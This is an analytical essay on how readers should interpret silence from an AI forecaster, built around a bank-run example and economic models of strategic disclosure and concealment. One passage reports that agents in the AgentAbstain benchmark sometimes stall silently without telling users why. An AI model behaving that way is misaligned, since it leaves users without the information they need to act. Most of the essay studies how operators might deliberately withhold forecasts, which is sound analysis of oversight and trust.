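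Suppose that 40 of 100 shaky banks will fail, and that depositors withdraw from a bank if its chance of failure is 30% or more. If the forecaster learns the truth about every bank, depositors stay with the 60 sound ones. If it instead runs a crude check that catches only 15 of the 40 failing banks, the other 85 pass. Of those, 25 will fail, which is 29%, so depositors stay with all 85. They have the odds right, and the forecaster has concealed nothing from them about the banks that passed. But a forecaster that wants to prevent runs will choose the crude check, and unraveling cannot force it to publish information it deliberately avoided learning.

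### Penalties for withholding

Fining a newspaper when an inspection exposes concealment can lead it to disclose less. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who may later have to compensate buyers for hiding an estimate. In the model, the seller discloses less often when damages are larger or detection is more likely.

This happens because the money goes to the buyers. Dye's 2015 draft, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, explains that a buyer who hears nothing gets the asset plus a possible claim for damages. Buyers therefore pay more when the seller is silent, which makes silence more attractive. Damages are a multiple of the amount the buyer overpaid, so a seller whose estimate is right at the threshold, and who has not been overpaid, would owe none. That seller still compares the price after disclosure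 with the price after silence, which is now higher.

Let *q* be the chance of detection and *β* the multiple of the overpayment that the seller must pay. In the letters used here, Dye's condition for the threshold becomes

*p* (*μ* − *T*) = (1 − *p*) (1 − *qβ*) E[max(*T* − *x*, 0)],

provided *qβ* is below 1. The only change from the earlier equation is the factor 1 − *qβ*, which shrinks the shortfall from hidden scores because buyers expect to recover part of it. Suppose *p* is 25%, and the newspaper is caught half the time and then pays depositors the full amount by which they overestimated the bank. With evenly spread scores, the threshold rises from 33.3 to 38.7, and the forecaster hides 16 more of the 300 scores it has. The threshold is the same as it would be with no damages and a 40% chance of ignorance. Of the 38.7 points that silence is now worth, 33.5 come from the average score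 of the silent banks and 5.2 from the right to compensation.

The result depends on who receives the money and how the penalty is set. If the newspaper paid the same damages to the state, depositors would have no claim to count on, and the threshold would stay at 33.3. A flat fine paid to the state would lower the threshold, because a forecaster that hid a score just below it would also have to pay the fine. With an expected fine of 10 points, the forecaster would hide only scores below 24.1.

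*Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* reports that Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) reached a similar conclusion. They call Dye's result a pure insurance effect, and show that it need not hold if managers also lose reputation when their concealment is discovered, because they then disclose the very worst news. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* adds a model in which managers receive news at random times between compulsory reports. In this model, mid-range damages can make managers switch from withholding bad news to disclosing everything. The paper also cites Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), who found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits were more likely to warn investors of poor earnings. This is evidence against Dye's effect being the main force in practice, but a warning also changes a company's risk of being sued, so it is difficult to separate the effect of each on the other.

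Dye assumes that the investigator never accuses a seller who really had no information. An inspector of AI forecasters could not guarantee this. If the inspector's signal were right in three cases out of four, the inspector would wrongly accuse the newspaper of concealment over 25 of the 100 banks its forecaster knew nothing about. The newspaper could avoid these accusations by forbidding its forecaster to abstain, but the forecaster would then give depositors guesses about banks it knew nothing about.

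A newspaper liable only for concealing forecasts that its system has produced can avoid liability by never asking the system about the banks that look weak. Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that spends money to detect firms that withhold information, and fines the ones it catches. In their model, stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search for less information.

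## How past answers and long silences change the next silence

A forecaster that had a bank's score last quarter probably has similar data this quarter, so a depositor who remembers its past answers has reason to revise *p*. Einhorn and Ziv (2008) study this in a model where companies decide each period whether to disclose. A manager who has information in one period is likely to have it in the next, and disclosing it has a cost. Investors learn from each disclosure that the manager was informed, so they are more suspicious if the manager says nothing next time. Einhorn and Ziv therefore describe a disclosure as an implicit commitment to disclose again, and conclude that managers who foresee this are less willing to disclose.

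### How an answer weakens the next excuse

Suppose the newspaper asks its forecaster about a different bank each quarter. The forecaster can score a bank only in quarters when it has access to a database of bank accounts, and depositors can't tell whether it does. If it has access in one quarter, it has a 90% chance of access in the next. If it lacks access, it has a 70% chance of lacking access in the next. In the long run it lacks access a quarter of the time, so *p* starts at 25%. Scores are evenly spread, publishing is free, and for now the forecaster cares only about the current bank.

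If the forecaster published a score last quarter, depositors know that it had access then, and *p* is 10%. If it was silent in the first quarter, the square-root rule gives a 50% chance that it lacked access, so *p* in the second quarter is halfway between 10% and 70%, or 40%. The threshold is 38.7 after that silence, compared with 24.0 after a published score. The forecaster would therefore publish a score of 30 if it had published one last quarter, but hide it if it had been silent.

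By the third quarter, depositors can draw on two past quarters. The last row of the table shows what would happen if access in one quarter were independent of access in the next.

| History before the third quarter | Chance of ignorance (*p*) | Threshold | Chance that an informed forecaster publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the second quarter | 10% | 24.0 | 76% |
| Last answered in the first quarter | 29% | 35.0 | 65% |
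| Never answered | 48% | 40.9 | 59% |
| Access does not persist | 25% | 33.3 | 67% |

An answer from two quarters ago still matters, because depositors who know that the forecaster had access in the first quarter are slower to believe that it lost access in the second.

Each silence in a run makes it more believable that the forecaster lacks access, but only up to a point. In the bank example, *p* never rises above 54%, and the threshold levels off at 42.4. The more believable it is that the forecaster lacks access, the more scores it hides, so its next silence is weaker evidence that it lacks access.

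### Staying silent to protect later silences

A forecaster that considers only the current bank and has just answered publishes more often than it would if access did not persist (76% against 67%). Einhorn and Ziv's managers also care about future periods, and answering now would make their later silences harder to excuse.

The same thing happens in the bank example if the forecaster cares equally about two banks, one this quarter and one next quarter. If it publishes the first bank's score, depositors will correctly put *p* at 10% next quarter, and the second bank's standing will average 50. If it stays silent, depositors will put *p* at about 38%, although the forecaster knows it is really 10%. Hiding a bad second score will then hurt the second bank's standing less, and that standing will average 55.3.

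Publishing now therefore loses the forecaster 5.3 points next quarter. This loss works like the publishing costs described earlier, except that no money is paid. It raises the first-quarter threshold from 33.3 to 38.9, so the forecaster hides some scores that it would have published if it cared only about the first bank. In the second quarter there is no later silence to protect, so the forecaster no longer has this extra reason to hide scores.

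The commitment is a greater burden when publishing itself carries a penalty. Suppose the forecaster also loses 10 points each time it publishes, and it considers one quarter at a time. If it has data in the second quarter, it will publish 65% of the time after an answer and 52% of the time after a silence, so answering once makes it more likely to lose another 10 points.

Einhorn and Ziv expect managers with a long time horizon to hold back more, because they have more future silences to protect. They also expect a larger effect in a stable, predictable environment. In the bank example, the forecaster would have nothing to protect if access in one quarter were unrelated to access in the next. For an AI forecaster, a new model or data supplier might weaken that connection. Einhorn and Ziv also expect risk-averse managers to hold back more.

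An answer can also change how readers see earlier silences. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) studies senders who want readers to believe that they rarely have anything to disclose. Some hide good news as well as bad, and others hide some good news and disclose some bad news. Either policy makes readers less skeptical of the sender's past and future silences.

In the bank example, depositors estimate a bank at 33.3 when the forecaster is silent about it in the first quarter. If the forecaster then publishes another bank's score in the second quarter, depositors conclude that the forecaster probably had access all along, and their estimate of the first bank falls to 25. If the forecaster is silent again, the estimate rises to 38.2. A newspaper still worried about the first bank could therefore have a reason to withhold a good score for the second.

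Grubb uses the model to explain why Google did not give analysts quarterly earnings guidance. He also applies it to Tony Blair, who refused as British prime minister to discuss his son's vaccine record during a scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If a politician discusses family matters whenever the facts are harmless, the next refusal reveals more.

### Results that support or weaken an excuse

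Readers often learn later what the predictor could have told them. Suppose the forecaster was silent about a bank in the first quarter, and a regulator then publishes the bank's score. If the score was 80, an informed forecaster would have published it, so depositors conclude that the forecaster lacked access. They set *p* at 70% for the next quarter, which lets the forecaster hide scores up to 45.6.

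If the score was 20, the forecaster would have been silent with or without access. Depositors learn nothing about its access from the silence, so *p* returns to 25% and the threshold to 33.3. An informed forecaster then publishes 67% of the time, compared with 54% after the good result.

Einhorn and Ziv expect managers to be especially reluctant to disclose after a long history of silence and impressive performance. The bank example suggests that this is because such managers have the best excuse for staying silent, and so the most to lose by disclosing.

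### Evidence from company forecasts

Companies tend to repeat their past decision to issue an earnings forecast or stay silent. Some companies may be easier to forecast year after year, so this pattern alone does not support Einhorn and Ziv. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* tries to separate such lasting differences from the effect of the past decision. It combines a natural experiment with a statistical model that allows companies to differ, and attributes 70.3% of the correlation between decisions over time to the effect of past decisions.

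The study also finds that the link between good performance and disclosure is stronger when past decisions matter more, which the paper presents as consistent with Einhorn and Ziv's theory. The evidence that past decisions affect later ones is more direct than the evidence that investors' suspicion is the reason. A company that has built a forecasting department may keep forecasting because the next forecast costs little, even if investors' suspicion doesn't influence its decision.

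Researchers have also fitted models to these forecasts to estimate how much managers hide. In the model by Bertomeu and colleagues that put withholding by informed managers at 17%, investors' growing skepticism after a silence reduces strategic withholding by a third. Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) give reputation a larger role in a later model, described in *The dynamics of concealment*. They estimate that 80% of companies manage information strategically, that managers know more than outsiders about half the time, and that companies conceal information about 40% of the time. In their model, this concealment raises market uncertainty by just under 8%, compared with 3% in the earlier model. Because estimates from the same kind of data differ this much, a reader cannot be very sure how often a silent manager is hiding something.

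### A price that falls while nothing happens

Between a company's compulsory reports, investors may have to interpret one long silence instead of a series of separate ones. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2022), in *The Kind of Silence*, model a manager who receives news at random moments that investors cannot see. A "candid" manager publishes all news at once, and a "sparing" manager publishes only news above a threshold. If investors think the manager is sparing, the value of silence, *V*, falls continuously at the rate

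d*V*/d*t* = −*a* *h*(*t*) *V*,

where *a* is the average rate at which news arrives and *t* runs from 0 at the last disclosure to 1 at the next compulsory report. The factor *h*(*t*) equals 2Φ(*σ*(1 − *t*)/2) − 1, where *σ* measures how much the company's value fluctuates and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It shrinks to zero as the report approaches, because there is less and less left to learn before then. If investors think the manager is candid, silence means that no news has arrived, and the price stays level.

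In one of their examples, about one piece of news arrives per period and the company's value is highly volatile. A company that stays silent for the whole period loses 44% of its value if the manager is sparing throughout, but 29% if the manager is candid for the first 26% of the period and sparing afterward.

The same example has another equilibrium, in which the manager is sparing until 57% of the period has passed and candid from then on. The price of a silent company falls by 36% before the switch and then stops falling. Investors can therefore interpret the same long silence differently depending on which pattern they expect, and Gietzmann and Ostaszewski leave that expectation to convention or experience.

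When news arrives more often, the early candid phase is shorter, because a candid manager would have to publish more bad news. If news is rare enough, the manager can remain candid throughout. These results depend on the manager's assumed rewards, which include a penalty for letting the price rise too far above the level that sparing behavior would produce. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that a manager who has been candid so far will remain so. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski advise investors to consider both the manager's record and how long the manager expects to stay in the job.

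### One question that stays unanswered

Suppose the newspaper asks its forecaster in January whether the regulator will close a certain bank at the end of the following year. The regulator closes 5% of such banks. The forecaster does not know the answer at first, but it finds conclusive evidence at a steady average rate of *a* = 0.5 a month, whether the bank will fail or survive. It publishes "will survive" as soon as it finds evidence of that, and it never publishes "will fail".

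After *t* months, the chance that the forecaster has found nothing is e^(−*at*). This takes the place of *p* in the earlier formula, so

chance of failure after *t* months of silence = *b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*) e^(−*at*)].

After six months, the forecaster has yet to clear a fraction e^(−3), or about 5%, of the sound banks. Of 1,000 such banks, 950 are sound, and the forecaster has cleared all but 47 of them. It has published nothing about the 50 that will fail, so 50 of the 97 banks without an answer, or about 51%, will fail.

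| Months of silence | Chance that the forecaster has found nothing, before counting its silence | Chance that the bank will fail | Chance that the silent forecaster is ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 13% | 92% |
| 4 | 14% | 28% | 76% |
| 6 | 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 96% | 5% |

Each month of silence multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.65. The chance of failure rises slowly at first because the odds start at 1 to 19, but it rises by more than 20 percentage points between the fourth and sixth months. If depositors withdraw their money when that chance reaches 30%, they will do so after about 4.2 months of silence, although nothing has happened to the bank.

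If the forecaster finds evidence ten times as fast, the run comes after about 13 days. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) similarly concludes that when a company's manager receives news fast enough, investors stop believing that a silent manager is uninformed.

A long silence on one question therefore counts against the bank, while a run of silences on different questions made it more plausible that the forecaster simply didn't know the answer. The cases differ because depositors in the January example already know that the forecaster is looking and how fast it finds evidence. If they are unsure whether it can find anything at all, a long silence also suggests that it cannot.

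Suppose depositors think there is a 10% chance that the forecaster has no access to useful evidence and never will. Their estimate of the chance of failure then cannot rise above 34.5%, however long the silence lasts, and the run comes after 7.4 months instead of 4.2. If they think there is a 50% chance that the forecaster will never have such access, their estimate never exceeds 9.5%, and there is no run. An operator that wants to leave a question unanswered for a long time therefore benefits if people doubt that the forecaster can answer it.

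### When evidence grows old

The answer to the January question doesn't change. Kolb and Zhou point out that in such cases the sender publishes good evidence immediately and never publishes bad evidence, whether or not the evidence is dated. Dates matter when the truth can change, because old bad news may no longer be true.

Suppose banks move between sound and weak. Sound banks turn weak at a rate of 1% a month and weak banks recover at a rate of 19% a month, so 5% are weak at any time. The forecaster still finds evidence at a rate of 0.5 a month, but only once for each bank, and the evidence shows the bank's condition on the day it is found.

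If the evidence has a verifiable date, the forecaster waits about 7.3 months before publishing a finding that the bank is weak. By then many weak banks have recovered, and readers who see the old finding put the chance that the bank is still weak at 27%. Their estimate would be the same if the forecaster stayed silent, so publishing doesn't make the bank look worse. From then on, publishing is better than silence, because readers who have seen the one piece of evidence no longer take the absence of good news as a bad sign.

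The chance that a silent bank is weak rises from 5% to 27% over those months and stays there, below the 30% at which depositors run. As the months pass, the forecaster publishes its older findings of weakness, so any it is still hiding are less than 7.3 months old.

If the evidence has no date, the forecaster cannot prove that a finding of weakness is old. Readers must average over the possible dates, and publishing the finding immediately lowers their estimate of the bank's strength. Kolb and Zhou show that a sufficiently impatient forecaster may then withhold bad evidence past any given date. The forecaster cannot make a habit of publishing such evidence as it arrives, because readers would then treat each finding as new and be certain that the bank was weak.

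In one equilibrium, the forecaster releases its bad evidence in bursts at regular intervals. Between bursts, the hidden evidence ages, which softens the effect of releasing it. If the forecaster publishes nothing at one of the scheduled times, depositors learn that it had no evidence, and their estimate returns to the average for all banks. Silence a day after a scheduled time would therefore be much more reassuring than silence a day before it.

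Undated good evidence can also make an early silence mean less. In one of Kolb and Zhou's examples, a condition can turn bad but never recovers. If readers start out more than 75% confident that the condition is good, the sender at first publishes nothing, so readers learn nothing from its silence about what evidence it has. Later the sender releases its stored good evidence at random times, and silence becomes a bad sign. Eventually the sender publishes good evidence as soon as it arrives. If readers' initial confidence is 50% or below, the sender does this from the beginning.

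### Why a late answer can look better

Readers may also learn something from how long an answer took. In a model by Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), a manager can receive several pieces of evidence over two periods about a company whose value stays the same. Kolb and Zhou report that investors in this model interpret later disclosures more favorably, even though the evidence's arrival time is unrelated to the company's value.

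This can happen because waiting is more useful to a manager who is still missing information. Suppose the forecaster assesses a bank's loans and its cash reserves, and so far has only a fairly good score for the loans. It cannot take back that score once published, but if it waits, it may obtain an excellent score for the reserves and publish only that. Depositors would then be unsure whether it ever scored the loans.

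A forecaster that already knows the reserves are poor has no such hope, so it has less reason to delay publishing the loan score. If a forecaster publishes that score early, depositors should suspect that it is hiding the reserves score. If it publishes the same score late, it is more likely not to have known about the reserves, so the bank's standing is higher.

This favorable reading applies to the answer, not to the silence before it. A depositor may be right to grow more worried during six months without a forecast and still, when a partial forecast finally arrives, think better of the bank than if the same forecast had appeared on the first day.

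### Whether an AI forecaster gains from seeming ignorant

An AI forecaster's past answers affect what readers conclude from its silence, even when it follows a fixed rule and does not plan its silences. Suppose the earlier forecaster, whose access to bank accounts tends to last from quarter to quarter, now answers only whether a bank will fail. Suppose also that 5% of banks fail and the newspaper withholds every "will fail" answer. If the forecaster answered last quarter, its silence now means the bank has a 34.5% chance of failing. If it was also silent last quarter, the chance is only 7.8%.

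Because depositors would withdraw at a 30% chance of failure, an answer about one bank could lead to a run on the next if the newspaper then said nothing about it. The newspaper therefore has a reason to make its forecaster seem ignorant. It could withhold every forecast, good or bad, for one quarter before asking about a bank it wanted to protect. Even if depositors knew this was deliberate, they would put *p* at the long-run 25% and, after silence about the next bank, put its chance of failure at 17.4%. Grubb's reticent senders do much the same when they hide good news.

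The tests that developers use to compare language models, by contrast, tend to encourage guessing. Like the training that Mohamadi and colleagues criticize, most of them penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention. Among the influential benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on multiple-choice benchmarks, a model scores better by guessing even when it knows nothing.

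*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when not to act. In 17.8% of the runs where they should hold back, the agents do nothing but also fail to tell the user why. Although the benchmark is designed to reward restraint, it counts these runs as failures because a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on. If these runs received full credit, the Kimi K2.5 model would gain 24.1 percentage points on the main measure.

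Forecasting tests can make silence unnecessary, because a forecaster that knows nothing about a bank can still publish the base rate. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares AI forecasters trained on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, and reports both their accuracy and the share of forecasts that are missing. Suppose a newspaper scores forecasts by squared error and treats a blank as a forecast of 50%. A blank then has an error of 0.25. If the base rate is 5%, a forecast of 5% for an unknown bank has an average error of only 0.0475, so a forecaster trained on this score would always publish a number.

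If depositors knew that the forecaster's model always produced a number, they would conclude from a blank in the newspaper that someone had withheld the forecast. The newspaper could instead print a 5% chance of failure for a bank that the model rates as likely to fail, but that would be a lie rather than silence. Nobody could prove the lie from one bank, but over many banks given a 5% chance, more than 5% would fail.

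A different scoring rule removes much of the incentive to seem either ignorant or informed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t* points, and to tell the model the value of *t* in advance. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Its average gain over always abstaining is

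share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − *t*).

With *t* at 0.75, a model that answers 60% of the questions and gets 80% of those right gains 0.03 points per question compared with always abstaining. If it also guessed on the rest and got half right, its accuracy would fall to 68% and it would lose 0.07 points per question.

So far, telling models the rule has not been enough to make them follow it. In earlier tests that the paper reviews, models that were told the stakes adjusted how often they abstained by less than the scoring called for, or not at all. A newspaper that announced *t* = 0.75 therefore could not promise depositors that each blank meant its model was less than 75% sure.

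## What growing trust in the AI's competence does to its silence

A newspaper may be unable to promise depositors what its forecaster's blanks mean, but depositors can keep a record of the blanks. Nearly all the streetcar companies that Bourveau and colleagues studied gave up their silence within two years, but a forecaster under a fixed rule keeps leaving blanks, so only the depositors' interpretation changes. Suppose again that the forecaster publishes every "will survive" and no "will fail", that it abstains whenever it has no answer, and that 5% of banks fail.

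### Learning from how often it abstains

Under this rule the forecaster cannot lack an answer more often than it is silent. If it has abstained on 12 of 200 banks, it lacked an answer for at most 6% of them, and probably for far fewer. About 10 of the 200 banks will fail, and the forecaster is silent about all of those, so only about two of its silences are about sound banks. Its chance of lacking an answer is therefore about 1%, and the newspaper cannot plausibly explain the next blank by saying that its forecaster often has no answer.

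The chance of failure after a silence is the base rate divided by the silence rate, *b*/*s*, but depositors have to estimate *s* from the record. A simple way is to start with a flat belief, which treats every silence rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* silences in *n* questions, the chance that the forecaster will be silent on the next question is then (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so

chance of failure after the next silence = *b* (*n* + 2) / (*k* + 1).

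| Record so far | Expected silence rate | Chance of failure after the next silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 8 silences in 20 questions | 41% | 12% |
| 2 silences in 20 questions | 14% | 37% |
| 20 silences in 200 questions | 10% | 48% |
| 12 silences in 200 questions | 6.4% | 78% |

The third and fourth records have the same silence rate, but the next silence is more alarming after the longer record because that record makes it less likely that the forecaster is usually silent.

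The flat belief is only an approximation, because it allows for silence rates below 5%, while a forecaster that hides every failure must be silent at least 5% of the time in the long run. If depositors instead spread their starting belief evenly from 5% to 100%, the last figure in the table falls from 78% to 71%, and the figure for 8 silences in 20 stays at 12%. With very few silences, the formula breaks down. After 2 silences in 200 questions, it gives a "chance" of more than 300%. In that case the forecaster has probably been publishing some of its bad news, since otherwise it would have been silent about roughly 10 banks.

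Depositors who know how AI forecasters usually behave would not start from a flat belief either. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots. The winner in spring 2026 answered 288 of 297 scored questions, leaving 3% unanswered. Metaculus's own bots answered 307 of 327 on average, and missed some because of service outages and badly formatted replies.

The tournament ranks bots by total score, which gives them a reason to answer even when they know nothing, so a low silence rate doesn't prove that a bot knows much. It shows only that the bot is rarely silent out of ignorance, but that is still what matters to a depositor looking at a blank answer.

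### Counting what follows a silence

Depositors can also skip the formula and count how many banks fail after the forecaster is silent about them. This requires no assumption about the newspaper's rule. If the forecaster hides nothing but knows less about troubled banks, the count will reflect that too.

Suppose a depositor is choosing between two views. Either silence means a 50% risk of failure, or it means nothing and the risk is the usual 5%. A failure after a silence is ten times likelier on the first view, and a survival is about half as likely. If three of the first six silent banks fail, the record favors the first view by a factor of

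(0.5/0.05)³ × (0.5/0.95)³ ≈ 146.

A depositor who had given that view only a 10% chance would now give it 94%. But small records can also mislead. If only one of the six banks had failed, the record would have favored the harmless view by about 2.5 to 1.

Collecting even six silences can take a long time. If the forecaster hides every failure, silence means a 50% risk only when the silence rate is 10%, so six silences require about 60 questions. A newspaper that covers every bank at once might collect six silences in its first issue and learn the outcomes a year later. One that asks about a single bank each quarter would need 15 years. A forecaster with a *p* of 1% is silent about 6% of the time, so six silences would require about 100 questions. As the forecaster improves, each silence becomes more alarming, but depositors have fewer silences to learn this from. They can learn the silence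 rate sooner because every question adds to the record immediately, without waiting to see what happens to the bank.

Three banks that fail in the same crisis are also weaker evidence than three that fail years apart, because one event may explain all three failures. Metaculus has a similar problem in its tournaments, so it gives some questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to be related.

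### Trusting that it knows and trusting that it tells

A depositor may come to trust that the forecaster has the answer (a low *p*). She may also trust that it will publish a bad answer (a low *w*, the share of known failures that it withholds). These two kinds of trust have opposite effects on how she interprets a silence. If the newspaper's rule now lets some "will fail" forecasts through, the earlier odds formula gives the following chances that a bank with no published forecast will fail.

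| Known failures withheld (*w*) | *p* = 50% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5% | 34.5% | 84% |
| Half | 7.3% | 22% | 73% |
| One in ten | 5.5% | 9.1% | 36% |
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the newspaper keeps withholding half of the failures it knows about while its forecaster improves from a *p* of 10% to 1%, the chance of failure after a silence rises from 22% to 73%. The newspaper is as candid as before, but its silence is now much less likely to be due to ignorance.

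Candor can make up for this only if it is nearly complete. If depositors run at a 30% chance of failure, a newspaper whose forecaster has a *p* of 10% can hide up to 79% of the failures it knows about without its silence causing runs. At a *p* of 1%, it can hide only about 7%.

A forecaster can have an accurate record without being candid. If it hides every bank failure it foresees and is right about every bank it does discuss, its published record is perfect. That record gives depositors good reason to think it knows whether the next bank will fail, but doesn't show that it would warn them. To judge its candor, depositors have to check whether the newspaper had published warnings about the banks that failed.

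This evidence also builds up slowly. Suppose a depositor knows that *p* is 1% but starts with a flat belief about how often the forecaster is silent on failing banks. She would need to see it correctly publish "will fail" for 11 failing banks in a row before a silence left her probability of failure below the 30% mark. At a 5% base rate, that takes about 220 banks.

### When the record does not fit the next question

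A forecaster's record is a good guide only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. Suppose the newspaper has covered large banks, and the forecaster was silent on 12 of 200 questions. The newspaper now turns to small lenders that publish few accounts. If the forecaster lacks an answer for a quarter of these, it will be silent on 29% of them, and a lender it is silent on has a 17% chance of failing. Depositors who rely on the old record would estimate that chance at 78% and start needless runs.

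Mixing subjects makes a depositor overestimate the risk after some silences and underestimate it after others. Suppose the forecaster is silent about 6% of domestic banks and 40% of foreign ones, and the newspaper covers equal numbers of each. A depositor who pools them gets a silence rate of 23% and a 22% chance of failure after any silence. The correct chance of failure is 83% after silence about a domestic bank and 12.5% after silence about a foreign one. She can fix this by keeping two records, but each will be half as long.

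The newspaper may also replace its model. If the old version was silent on 80 of 200 questions and the new one on 1 of its first 20, the chance of failure after the next silence is 14% based on the pooled record and 55% based on the new version's record alone. The depositor has to decide how much weight to give the old record, and this choice matters more when the new version's record is short.

New versions of a model do not change in a predictable direction. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. They graded the answers by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. On geopolitics,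 Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, though that category had only 34 questions.

Silence rates can also change for technical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a usable answer to all 1,502 of the later questions, while Sonnet 4.6 gave one to only 1,152, because the researchers' software could not read the formatting of the rest. A depositor who saw a forecaster's silence rate rise from 0 to 23% after such an upgrade might wrongly suspect a new policy of concealment.

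### What AI forecasters can know in late 2026

Depositors can supplement a short record with tests of how well AI systems forecast in general. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Early in 2026, superforecasters led the main public benchmark, ForecastBench, by 0.017 Brier points. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, projected that AI would catch up around November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. AI systems had already matched them in May on questions generated from data series such as share prices. In July, a system from the company Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median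 on questions taken from prediction platforms, which depend more on judgment about one-off events.

The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in difficulty between the questions they answered and those the AI models answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update as they go. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its 2024 baseline is growing less reliable.

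Metaculus's tournaments avoid this problem because professionals and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did in 2025, and about 0.3% lower in summer 2026. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing AI companies, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in another Metaculus contest, open to everyone.

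These tests mostly concern events a few months away. The closest thing to a subject breakdown comes from the spring tournament, where the bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with market prices for 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi, at five points in each market's life. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market price in sports and economics, but all ten models did worse than the price in politics and finance. Four models beat the price just after a market opened, and none did just before it closed. Newer systems are stronger, but the differences between subjects are a reason not to apply one *p* to every subject.

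The pattern over time arises because market prices improve faster than the models' forecasts as an event approaches, not because the models know less. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tested three models at different times before the outcome and found that their forecasts improved, from 62–65% correct early in the forecasting period to 77–80% one day before the outcome.

Some kinds of question remain hard however near the event is. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models predicted whether a proposed scientific advance would work out with 46% to 52% accuracy in every field, about what guessing would achieve. They predicted the timing of advances much better in AI than in chemistry. Even in AI, forecasters have been too cautious. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading human and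 AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and that AI has since solved one. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Experts think the systems have improved but still trail the best humans. So if the newspaper's forecaster is silent on whether one bank will fail if another does, ignorance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for silence on an ordinary question.

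These accuracy figures don't measure *p*, the chance that the forecaster has no answer, because the tests score a probability for every question. We can make a rough estimate of *p* by assuming that a forecaster either knows the outcome for certain or falls back on the base rate. Its known answers then add no error, so *p* equals its Brier score divided by the base rate's Brier score. In the test by Li and colleagues, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions, and the base rate scored about 0.216, which implies a *p* of 85% to 89%. If a bank forecaster had a *p* that high and hid every failure it foresaw, its silence would raise our estimate of the chance of failure only from 5% to about 6%. But these were models from 2025 without web search, and the estimate ignores the partial knowledge that real forecasters have about many questions.

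Matching the best humans does not imply a low *p* either. When nobody can tell how an event will turn out, experts and AI will both give vague forecasts and score equally. If an AI forecasts only as well as experts do, its ignorance is about as believable as theirs. A depositor might put *p* at 10% for a large bank that experts find easy to judge, with the outcome due next week, and at 50% for an obscure lender a year ahead. Silence about the large bank would then alarm the depositor much more.

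If a public market already prices an event, an AI system can at least look up the price, so a newspaper could hardly claim that its forecaster had no idea about the question. But the forecaster may know little beyond that price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price they received, though a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came close. If the forecaster knows little more than the price, its silence conceals little that depositors can't look up. Silence is more informative about a bank with no traded shares and no market on its survival, provided the forecaster has some other source.

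### Failures that silence helps cause

Counting failures is a poor test of what silence means if depositors act on it. In the earlier example, a sound bank had a 5% chance of failing in calm conditions and a 60% chance in a run. Suppose the forecaster's blanks are random, but depositors run on every silent bank. The chance of exactly three failures among six such banks is 28%. If silence instead caused no runs and correctly signaled a 50% risk, the chance would be 31%. Those three failures favored "50% risk" over "no meaning" by a factor of 146, but they cannot distinguish a warning from a run that the silence started.

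Depositors may then become more confident in a false belief with every issue. The opposite error can also occur if a regulator takes silence as a warning and rescues the bank. The bank survives, so the silence looks harmless in the record.

Alexander discusses the same difficulty in political forecasting. If the economy tends to be bad after one party wins, the party may have caused the trouble, or it may have won because the economy was already declining. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying whether AI can tell such cases apart. They use the strategy game *Freeciv* because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

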